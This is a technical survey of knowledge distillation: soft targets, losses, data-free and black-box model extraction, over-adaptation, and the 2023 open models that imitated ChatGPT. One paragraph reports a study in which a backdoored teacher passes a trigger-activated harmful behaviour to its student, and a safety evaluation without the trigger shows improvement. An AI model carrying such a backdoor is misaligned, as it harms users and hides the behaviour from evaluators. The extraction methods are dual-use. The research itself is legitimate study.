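# Training one model on another model's outputs: what transfers, over-adaptation and the risks of synthetic supervision

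## What a model can learn from another model's outputs

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress a large, slow model into a small one, but a teacher can also be as small as its student, or worse at the task. Companies now distil their own large language models into cheaper ones. Companies and others also train on text from models they do not own, usually knowing little about the data used to train those models.

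A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset of human writing or of answers from another model, called the teacher.

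### From model compression to distillation

In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil wanted the accuracy of an ensemble, a large group of models with pooled predictions, without having to run all of them. Their method was model compression. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes it as passing unlabelled data through the ensemble, recording its scores, and training a single small neural network to reproduce them. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers, or weights) and were often just as accurate.

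Oddly, in Ba and Caruana's experiments, a network learned more from a teacher's scores than a similar network learned from the dataset's labels. On TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, they trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise speech sounds from the labels, and it misidentified 23.1% of the sounds. They then trained a network of about the same size without the labels, using the scores that an ensemble of nine deeper networks gave to the same recordings. Its error was 21.6%, compared with 18.5% for the ensemble itself. Part of their explanation is that a teacher can smooth over mistakes in the labels, and that its scores are easier to learn from where the true pattern is complicated.

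Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the technique distillation and explained more fully what information the scores contain. A classifier looking at a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the label "BMW" doesn't include that information. Hinton and colleagues called the teacher's full list of probabilities soft targets, as opposed to the hard target of a single answer. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller one to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74.

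Many of the informative probabilities are tiny. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and numbers that small barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A model computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each option, and the option's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the usual probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. For example, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

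### What the trainer can see

How much of this a student can use depends on the access that its trainer has to the teacher.

A trainer with the teacher's weights can read its internal activations, logits and probabilities for any text, and can start the student as a copy of the teacher. A trainer without the weights may still get the full list of next-token probabilities at every position. With black-box access, the trainer sees only the teacher's finished text, and not its probabilities, weights or training data. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "white-box" for cases in which the trainer can read the teacher's probabilities or internal states.

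Converting a model's logits to probabilities loses information, and converting the probabilities to text loses far more. Ba and Caruana point out that the logits 10, 20, 30 and the logits −10, 0, 10 produce identical probabilities, so even a complete list of probabilities does not determine the logits that produced it.

Companies have given different levels of access to their models. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) gave three examples from the time. Anyone could download GPT-2's weights, an early service for GPT-3 returned the probability of each token it wrote, and the chat service for GPT-4 returned only the response. Zhao and Zhu remarked that owners tended to release less about more powerful models. Chi and colleagues also mention a practical obstacle to using token probabilities. If the teacher and student split text into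 different tokens, their probability lists do not line up, and matching them is awkward even for a trainer who can see both.

### The distillation loss, with and without probabilities

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is and that training pushes down. For distillation the usual choice is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write q(k) for the teacher's probability that the next word is k, and p(k) for the student's. Then

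$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}=\sum_k q(k)\log q(k)\;-\;\sum_k q(k)\log p(k).$$

The value is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The trainer sums it over all positions in a text. The text is usually fixed in advance, but in on-policy distillation the student writes it during training and the teacher scores or corrects it.

The first sum on the right contains only the teacher's probabilities, so training the student doesn't change it. Minimizing the KL divergence is therefore the same as minimizing the remaining part, −∑ q(k) log p(k), which is the cross-entropy. Suppose a teacher gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.887. The teacher's entropy, which is the first sum with its sign reversed, is 0.802. The difference,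 0.085, is the KL divergence that training can still remove.

Now hide the probabilities. The cross-entropy is an average, namely the average of −log p(k) over words drawn from the teacher, and one can estimate an average from a sample without knowing the probabilities behind it. If the teacher has written the words k₁ to k_N, the estimate is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(k_i).$$

Developers already use this loss to fine-tune on human text, so black-box distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset that another model wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the same step as replacing the teacher's list of probabilities with one that has a 1 for the word that appeared and a 0 for every other word.

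A trainer who can see the probabilities in the example can read all three directly, but one who sees only text has to estimate them by counting sampled words. In 100 samples, the second word appears about 20 times, and the standard error of its estimated probability is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.004 takes 10,000 samples. A batch of 100 could easily contain the three words 66, 23 and 11 times, and a student that fits the batch perfectly would learn probabilities of 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11, including the sampling error.

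Zhao and Zhu worked out how fast the student's error can shrink as the number of examples grows. Suppose there are S possible inputs, A possible outputs and n examples, and measure the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. In the worst case, the error falls like √(SA/n) when the student gets only sampled outputs, like SA/n when it also gets the teacher's probability for each sampled output, and like S/n when it gets the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. In the last case, a single example gives the student all the teacher's probabilities for that input, so the only remaining error comes from inputs that don't appear in the examples.

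In their middle case, an easy mistake is to weight each sampled word by the probability the teacher gave it. The sampling already favours likely words, so this counts the probability twice, and the student's probabilities drift towards being proportional to the squares of the teacher's. In the example they would settle near 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and more data would not help. Zhao and Zhu give a different loss that corrects this.

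The theory treats every input as a separate problem, but language models don't learn that way. A trainer hardly ever collects 100 continuations of the same half-sentence. The student sees one and combines it with what it has learned from thousands of similar half-sentences. The rates therefore help show what information text leaves out, but they are a poor predictor of how much text a real student needs.

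### Whole sentences as training data

Text-only training of this kind goes back to machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) observed that a translation model is meant to produce sentences, while the usual distillation loss compares teacher and student one word at a time. They wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, but the exact loss has a term for every possible sentence, which is too many to add up.

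One method replaces the teacher's entire distribution with a single sentence, the most probable translation that a search procedure could find. The loss becomes −log p(ŷ | s), where s is the source sentence and ŷ is the teacher's translation. The procedure is to train a teacher, have it translate the whole training set, and train the student on those translations in the ordinary way.

This approximation worked even though the chosen sentence accounted for little of the teacher's probability. Kim and Rush measured its share at 1.3% on average for German and English and 2.3% for Thai and English. For translation from English to German, students trained on the teacher's sentences beat students trained on its word-by-word probabilities, and the best one ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. For Thai, the two methods performed about equally well.

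Taking the teacher's most probable output differs from sampling because it leaves the alternatives out of the data. In the three-word example, a teacher that always writes its most probable word produces 100 copies of it. The student learns probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, and never sees the alternatives at 0.20 and 0.10. One good sentence is enough for translation, and Kim and Rush report that training on the single best one worked well, though they mention random sampling as the alternative that estimates the full loss.

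In classification, training on a teacher's probabilities does not always work better than training on its top answers alone. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) suggests one reason, which is that a very large teacher can be badly calibrated, so its probabilities are poor estimates of the true ones even though its top answers are still right. The extra detail in the soft targets is then partly wrong.

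### Traces of data the student never saw

A teacher's training data can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues tested how much gets through by removing every 3 from the digits they used to train the student. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors came from a single constant, the student's bias term for "3", which was too low. After they raised it, the student misread 14. They chose the correction by looking at test performance, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Still, the student got 98.6% of the threes right, and it could have learned their shape only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. The teacher's final answers alone would have conveyed almost none of this information, since a good teacher hardly ever calls a 2 a 3.

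*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) used teachers that had memorised data with no underlying structure. The teachers' probabilities still passed on information about memorised examples that the experimenters had held back from the student. The student could not have worked this information out from a pattern, as it might have done with a 3.

Smith, Xu and Garcia-Olano (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, tested what models had memorised by giving them the first 50 tokens of training examples. Distilled students had memorised less than half as much as a model of the same size trained directly on the data. Students trained on hard outputs memorised about as much overall as students trained on probabilities, but they memorised over 2.7 times as many of the examples specific to the teacher, even though hard outputs carry less information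 per word.

A weaker kind of leak reveals only whether a given example was in the training set. According to *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), an attacker can sometimes learn this about the teacher's training data from the teacher's answers to other examples, and distillation does not adequately protect some training examples. What such tests can detect depends on the attacker's access. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that detects which prompts a trainer used for distillation. It requires the student's full next-token probabilities from before and after training, not just its replies, and a set of prompts that the attacker already knows were or were not used.

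A teacher model's outputs do not show where they came from. A probability of 0.20 may reflect a thousand different documents or one document copied a thousand times. A fluent sentence may be a quotation, a sound inference or an invention, and it may be impossible to tell which from the sentence alone.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

A trainer learns about the teacher only on the kinds of prompts the teacher is given. A thousand questions about cooking, for example, give no direct evidence about its algebra. Ba and Caruana found that compression works best with a very large set of inputs that excludes the teacher's own training examples, because the teacher is likely to have overfitted to those examples and its scores on them are least representative.

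Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines a good copy relative to a stated set of prompts and a stated class of tests. Hasan fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers from a larger model in the same family, using a suite of 5,000 prompts. For Qwen, the similarity in meaning between the teacher's and student's answers rose from 0.788 to 0.862. A separate judge model then tried to tell which of two answers came from the teacher. Its advantage over guessing fell from 0.158 to 0.081, where 0.10 would mean being right 60% of the time. The remaining detectable differences were mostly in formatting, technical questions and slightly altered prompts. Choosing prompts on which the teacher and student disagreed did not consistently beat a random selection spread over all the categories.

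Whether a bad trait transfers can also depend on the prompts. The on-policy survey describes an attack by Luo and colleagues in which the teacher has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. When the distillation set included prompts with the trigger, a clean student acquired the backdoor. The student also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so a safety evaluation that never used the trigger would have shown an improvement.

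### Over-adaptation

A student model over-adapts when it fits its teacher's errors, style or particular sample of outputs past the point where this helps it at the real task.

Ordinary overfitting is a different failure, though the two overlap. An overfitted model has learned chance details of its training examples and does worse on new examples from the same source, so the standard check is to hold some examples back. That check catches a student that has fitted the 66, 23 and 11 split of one batch, but it misses the teacher's consistent faults, because the held-back answers share them. Suppose a teacher consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A student that learns this error will agree with the teacher on every new wording of the question, and will score very well on held-back teacher answers.

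Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use "overadaptation" more loosely, almost as a synonym for overfitting, and their account applies whether or not another model wrote the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a set of instructions and found that averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's raised its score for following instructions, from 5.84 to 5.96 out of 10 in one comparison. Partly undoing the fine-tuning improved the skill it was meant to teach, so in that case the fine-tuning had moved the model too far toward its training data.

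Detecting over-adaptation to a teacher requires measuring the student's closeness to the teacher separately from its performance on the real task. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) did this for image classifiers. They measured closeness by how often teacher and student gave the same top answer on test images and by the average KL divergence between their predictions, and they measured performance by accuracy against the true labels. In one experiment, they added artificial images to the training set of a student with the same design as its teacher. Agreement with the teacher rose, but accuracy fell. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two differ, and it lost this advantage as it copied the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose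 together.

Agreement also has to be compared with a control, because accurate models agree with each other anyway. A model that is right 75% of the time must agree with one that is right 95% of the time on at least 70% of cases, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. A model that is right 55% of the time can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. The first student has copied something specific to its own teacher only if it agrees with that teacher more than the second student does.

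Language models can also perform well after distillation without closely matching their teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest models by up to 10%, but in mathematics they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. Good students often did not reproduce the teacher's reasoning either, though the study measured this by overlap in wording, which would miss the same argument in other words.

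A student model easily picks up its teacher's style, which is easy to mistake for skill. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from a student model's writing which of several teacher models it had learned from. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but the student's preferred sequences of parts of speech (nouns, verbs and so on) resembled its teacher's.

Chi and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5-Chat's answers by plain fine-tuning, and another by a method that rewards the student for answers a second model cannot distinguish from the teacher's. The plainly fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower than the other student. Its score rose from 50.0 before distillation to 50.6 after it on prompts like those in training, but fell from 49.1 to 48.2 on Dolly, a separate set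 of instructions. These differences are small, and the scores come from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with one it had written itself, so they partly measure closeness to GPT-4o. Establishing teacher hacking, in which a student gets closer to its teacher but further from the truth, requires a standard of truth that does not come from the teacher or a model like it.

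## Image classifiers trained without the original images

In the missing-digit experiment, a student trained without any images of 3s correctly classified nearly all the 3s in the MNIST test set after Hinton and colleagues corrected one bias term. The correction reduced its total test errors from 206 to 109. In a harsher version, they trained the student only on images of 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test set, which fell to 13.2% after they lowered its biases for 7 and 8. The student had learned about the other eight digits almost entirely from the probabilities the teacher assigned to them on images of 7s and 8s.

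Both students still trained on real handwriting, but in data-free distillation the student gets no real images. The trainer has a working teacher but not the images it was trained on, perhaps because they are private or were not kept. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, give the example of Facebook's DeepFace, a network trained on four million confidential images of users.

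### Noise and borrowed pictures

The simplest substitute for the missing images is random noise, which works surprisingly well on easy tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, fed random pixels to a teacher trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and trained a student on its answers. The student classified 88.0% of real digits correctly. With the same method, a student scored 14.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, compared with 10% for random guessing.

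An experiment by Micaelli and Storkey suggests why. They gave 1,000 images of noise to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the networks classified most of them as birds or frogs. A student can match such a teacher almost perfectly on noise without learning anything about other classes, such as trucks.

Real pictures of other things can work better if they are similar enough to the original images. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained students on the outputs of a CIFAR-10 teacher with 95.5% accuracy. The students reached 93.5% when the training images came from CIFAR-100, which draws on the same larger collection of photographs, but at most 66.6% with pictures of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Rare medical scans may have no close substitute, in which case the trainer has to generate images.

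### Searching for disagreement

Micaelli and Storkey trained a third network, the generator, to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree. Each round starts with a list of 100 random numbers, z, which the generator G turns into an image G(z). The teacher T and the student S both classify the image, and the training software computes the KL divergence between their probabilities. It then adjusts the generator's weights to make this divergence larger. Next it holds the images fixed and adjusts the student's weights ten times in a row to make the divergence smaller. The next round uses new random numbers, and the CIFAR-10 run had 80,000 rounds. The whole procedure is an attempt to solve

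$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big],$$

where L is the measure of disagreement and 𝔼 is the average over random draws of z. The teacher's weights never change.

To adjust the generator, the software needs the gradient, which measures how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing it means working backwards through both networks, which requires the teacher's weights. The method therefore needs no original data, but it cannot be used on a teacher whose weights are hidden. Micaelli and Storkey also had the student match some of the teacher's internal activations, and without this its accuracy fell by about two points on average.

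The objective does not reward realism, and the generator did not produce realistic pictures. Its early images looked like coarse textures and its later ones like fine, repetitive patterns with little meaning to a person. The student trained on these images had about a tenth as many weights as its teacher, yet it reached 83.7% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 91.0% for the same network trained on the real labelled images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the data-free student scored 94.1%, compared with 95.9% for distillation with all the real images. Micaelli and Storkey cite earlier evidence that patterns people can't interpret may still contain enough information to train a classifier that works on real photographs.

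They also checked how closely the student had copied the teacher. They altered real test images little by little until the student's answer changed from one category to another, and compared the two networks' probabilities for the new category along the way. On SVHN these differed by 0.09 on average for the data-free student and by 0.64 for a student distilled on real images, although the student distilled on real images was more accurate. The measure probably favours the data-free student, since its generator tends to find images like these slightly altered ones.

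### Using the teacher as a discriminator

At the time, researchers usually trained image generators with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN pairs the generator with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training the discriminator requires real images. Chen and colleagues' method, DAFL, instead uses the teacher as a fixed discriminator, since it has already learned from real images.

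A classifier's output doesn't show whether an image is real, so Chen and colleagues used other signs. Their loss favours images that the teacher confidently puts in one category, images that strongly activate its last layer of features, and batches spread evenly over the categories. On MNIST, the student scored 98.2% with the full method but 42.1% without the term for even spread, far below the result from plain noise.

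DAFL sends gradients back through the teacher and uses its internal features, so a trainer who sees only the teacher's outputs could not run it as described. Yet Chen and colleagues motivate the method partly by cases in which the teacher's weights and architecture are unknown.

### Rebuilding images from stored statistics

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepInversion, which creates images without a generator. It starts with random pixels and adjusts them directly over thousands of steps, until the teacher assigns the image to a chosen category. This process alone mostly produces noise that the teacher classifies in that category, and a student trained on such images scored 13.6% on CIFAR-10. Penalising jagged images and extreme pixel values raised the score to 30.0%.

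The large improvement came from numbers already stored inside the teacher. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations passing through them and keep a running mean and variance of those activations from training. Yin and colleagues added a penalty for invented images whose activations have different statistics:

$$R(x)=\sum_{l}\lVert \mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\rVert_2+\sum_{l}\lVert \sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_2 .$$

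Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance at layer l for a batch of synthetic images x, and the hats mark the stored values. With this penalty the student reached 91.4%. An adaptive version, which also favours images on which teacher and student disagree, reached 93.3%. The trainer needs the teacher's weights and stored statistics. Those statistics summarise the original images, so the method is data-free only in that it doesn't require the images themselves.

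Yin and colleagues then tried ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. After a long training schedule, a student trained on 140,000 invented images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a teacher of the same design. A shorter schedule gave 68.0% with the invented images and 72.3% with 127,000 real photographs from a different dataset. Making 215,000 images took 2,800 hours of graphics processor time, or about 260 with a faster version of the method.

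Luo, Sandler and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation*, trained a generator to match the stored statistics. Once trained, the generator can produce new images with little computation. Their CIFAR-10 student scored 95.02%, almost the same as its teacher. Chen and colleagues report a lower score, 94.34%, for distillation on real images, but the two students had different teachers, so the comparison doesn't show that generated images are better than real ones.

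### Working from outputs alone

A company that sells access to a classifier does not normally provide gradients, so Truong and colleagues estimated them with extra queries to the teacher. They sent it a generated image, then the same image moved a tiny step in a random direction, and measured how much the teacher and student disagreed on each. If the step increased the disagreement, they adjusted the generator to move its images in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite direction. One random direction gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but the estimate points at least slightly towards greater disagreement. When they reversed the direction at random half the time, the student never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

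The measure of disagreement also affected accuracy. The gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, leaving the generator little to learn from. Truong and colleagues therefore used the sum of absolute differences between logits, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. A service that returns probabilities doesn't reveal the logits, but they could recover them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean, because the logits averaged almost exactly zero in the three teachers they examined.

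The CIFAR-10 student needed 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the original training set, not counting the queries used to tune the method. SVHN was easier, with 2 million queries producing a student with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 96.2%.

| Method | What the trainer uses | Teacher on CIFAR-10 | Student on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on real images, reported by Chen and colleagues | Original images and teacher's probabilities | 95.58% | 94.34% |
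| Micaelli and Storkey | Gradients and internal activations | 94.73% | 83.69% |
| DAFL | Gradients and internal features | 95.58% | 92.22% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | Weights and stored statistics | 95.42% | 93.26% |
| Luo and colleagues | Weights and stored statistics | 95.05% | 95.02% |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities from 20 million queries | 95.5% | 88.1% |

Micaelli and Storkey's student was much smaller than the others, so its lower score does not mean that their method is worse.

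Truong and colleagues call their setting black-box, but their method still needs the teacher's probability for every category. *CaBaGe* (2024), a later paper on copying classifiers, reports that the method does badly when the teacher gives only the winning category. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) saves queries in another way, by training two students and using their disagreement to guide the generator. The trainer has full access to both students, and so can compute the gradient of their disagreement exactly without querying the teacher.

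### Where invented images fail

A generator can reach a low loss while producing very similar images, a failure called mode collapse. One of Luo and colleagues' generators produced realistic cars, but all of them were red. They suspected that once a generator produced an image the teacher classified with high confidence, the loss did little to push it toward different ones, so they trained many generators. On a version of ImageNet with tiny images, a student trained with one generator reached 15.9% accuracy, and a student trained with 100 reached 29.4%. With one generator for each of the 1,000 categories, the student reached 51.8%, close to the 55.0% of the same network trained on real labels. However, they computed the statistics for each category from 100 real images, so this was not strictly data-free.

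Stored statistics also help with variety. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025), reviewing earlier methods, credits them with more realistic images and less collapse. Even with these statistics, Yin and colleagues noticed that their images had similar colours and simplified backgrounds, with plain green for grass and blue for ocean, perhaps because a classifier retains only the features that distinguish the categories.

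Another problem with an adversarial generator is that it keeps changing. Truong and colleagues write that it "chases a moving target", because the images that expose a disagreement change whenever the student does. If the student trains only on the latest images, it may forget what it learned from earlier ones. Adaptive DeepInversion adds each new batch to the existing set, so old images stay in training, and *CaBaGe* describes an earlier method that replays old samples. Micaelli and Storkey got their results without reusing old images and counted this as an advantage. These experiments mainly tracked accuracy on real test images, so it isn't clear how much forgetting harms the student.

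A teacher has to put every image in some category, even an image unlike any real picture, and other networks may not agree with its label. Yin and colleagues tested this on images made from the network ResNet-50. When the images were made without the stored statistics, ResNet-50 put all of them in the intended category, but a different network, VGG-11, did so for only 6.7%. When the statistics were used, VGG-11 put 80.1% in the intended category.

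Realistic-looking images can still suit one network much better than another. Luo and colleagues used generators made from a ResNet-50 teacher to train students with different architectures. A ResNet-50 student reached 69.8% on ImageNet, 5.7 points below the same network trained on real images. A MobileNetV2 student reached 43.2%, nearly 27 points below. This resembles over-adaptation, but here the training images are already too closely fitted to the teacher before the student learns anything.

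### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to make the generators produce more varied images. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (2026) trains a generator against the student, much as Micaelli and Storkey did, and adds components that work on the frequencies in its images to increase diversity and stabilize training. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) drops the generator to avoid the overhead of training one, and uses only the teacher's logits.

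A bigger change is that a trainer can now start with a general image generator. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce the training images. Its query limit for a CIFAR-10 teacher is 5,000, while Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries. But Stable Diffusion learned from a huge number of real photographs, so the student benefits indirectly from real data even though it has no access to the teacher's dataset.

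*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) questions whether people compressing a model often have to work without any data. It reports that even a few real images give much better results than data-free methods. It also objects to using the teacher as a discriminator, since the teacher learned to classify images, not to tell real ones from generated ones. A few real images make it possible to train a proper discriminator.

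### Moving a fine-tuned skill without its dataset

The same difficulty arises with language models. A company may fine-tune a model on private data and later want the same skill in a newer model, when the data are no longer available. *TuneShift-KD* (Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues, 2026) transfers the skill using five examples from the original dataset, with the fine-tuned model as the teacher and the newer model as the student.

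Guan and colleagues give the five examples to a general language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, which writes 20 more like them. They discard its answers and have both the teacher and the base model it came from answer each question. They keep a question if the teacher assigns a perplexity below 1.5 to its own answer and at least 1.5 to the base model's answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens in an answer, where p is the probability the teacher gives each token, so a perplexity of 1.5 means a typical probability of about 0.67 per token. They repeat the procedure, using the surviving questions as new examples, until the generated dataset is as large as the original. The student then trains on the teacher's answers.

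The filter is meant to find questions on which fine-tuning changed the model. Write F for the teacher's distribution over answers, B for the base model's, and H for entropy. If the teacher scores one answer drawn from each model, the average difference in log-probability is

$$H(B)-H(F)+\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,F).$$

The first two terms measure how much more concentrated the teacher's answers have become, and the last measures how far the base model's answers are from the teacher's. When fine-tuning did not affect the answers to a question, F and B are about equal and the expression is close to zero.

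The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, solved only 15.2% of them, and the student, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, started at 40.0%. Training on the filtered answers raised the student's score to 44.8%, while training on unfiltered answers lowered it to 36.7%. The weak teacher could therefore help the stronger student, but only after filtering had removed most of the unhelpful material. Training on questions that both models answered with low perplexity raised the score only to 40.2%, which makes it less likely that the gain came simply from seeing more mathematics problems in the right format.

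In a test where Qwen models wrote their own questions, the student's score on GSM8K rose from 43.9% to 79.6%, ten points above its teacher's. The student must therefore have done more than copy the teacher's skill. It may have learned how to use abilities it already had, or how to present its answers.

TuneShift-KD starts from five real examples and needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so it is neither fully data-free nor black-box. The base model is less essential, since replacing it with another general model reduced the GSM8K gain from 4.8 points to 3.8. The Gemma student improved by 13.5 points on tests of basic Python programming, but by less than one point on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. Guan and colleagues attribute the small MMLU gain to the fact that its test questions cover different facts from its training questions, so learning the training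 facts gives a model little help on the test.

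## Open models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 no language model with public weights followed instructions nearly as well as OpenAI's models, and OpenAI kept its weights and training data private. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, under a non-commercial licence. Several university groups tried to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT by black-box distillation from OpenAI's models.

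### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a model made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on text generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group showed the OpenAI model 175 instructions with answers, all written by people, and had it generate more. Fine-tuning on the resulting 52,000 instructions and answers took three hours. In a blind comparison, the project's five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

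Taori and colleagues warned that their test was small. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which had lost that status in 1974.

Two weeks later, LMSYS released a second imitator, *Vicuna* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. LMSYS credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the announcement's title, and in the note for the asterisk it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

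The figure came from GPT-4, which gave each model's answers to 80 questions scores out of 10. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, a ratio of 92%. But GPT-4 scored two models at a time, and Vicuna's total rose to 704 when the other model was Alpaca, so Vicuna's scores depended partly on which model it was paired with. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

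Neither price included the cost of the base model. LMSYS put the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 135,000 hours of graphics processor time.

### High ratings and flat benchmarks

Many people in the technology industry concluded that companies like OpenAI would soon have no advantage over open models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with training sets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

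"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" distinguishes two kinds of imitation. Broad imitation tries to copy everything ChatGPT does. For this, the researchers collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord channels. Targeted imitation copies one skill, in this case answering questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers. The researchers showed ChatGPT a few of the benchmark's questions at a time and had it write 6,000 similar ones with short answers.

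About 70 crowd workers judged the broad imitators on 255 new prompts. Three workers saw each pair of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a student, and either chose the better one or called a tie. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so the student didn't necessarily win most comparisons. Two equally good models that tied 40% of the time would each score 70%. The result was still impressive for a model so cheap to train. More training data barely changed the ratings, but using a larger student raised them.

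Gudibande and colleagues tested the students, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT, on Natural Questions, MMLU and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Broad imitation did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, however much data they used. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added a second test of targeted imitation, in which students were trained on ChatGPT's summaries of online posts and then summarised news articles.

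| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

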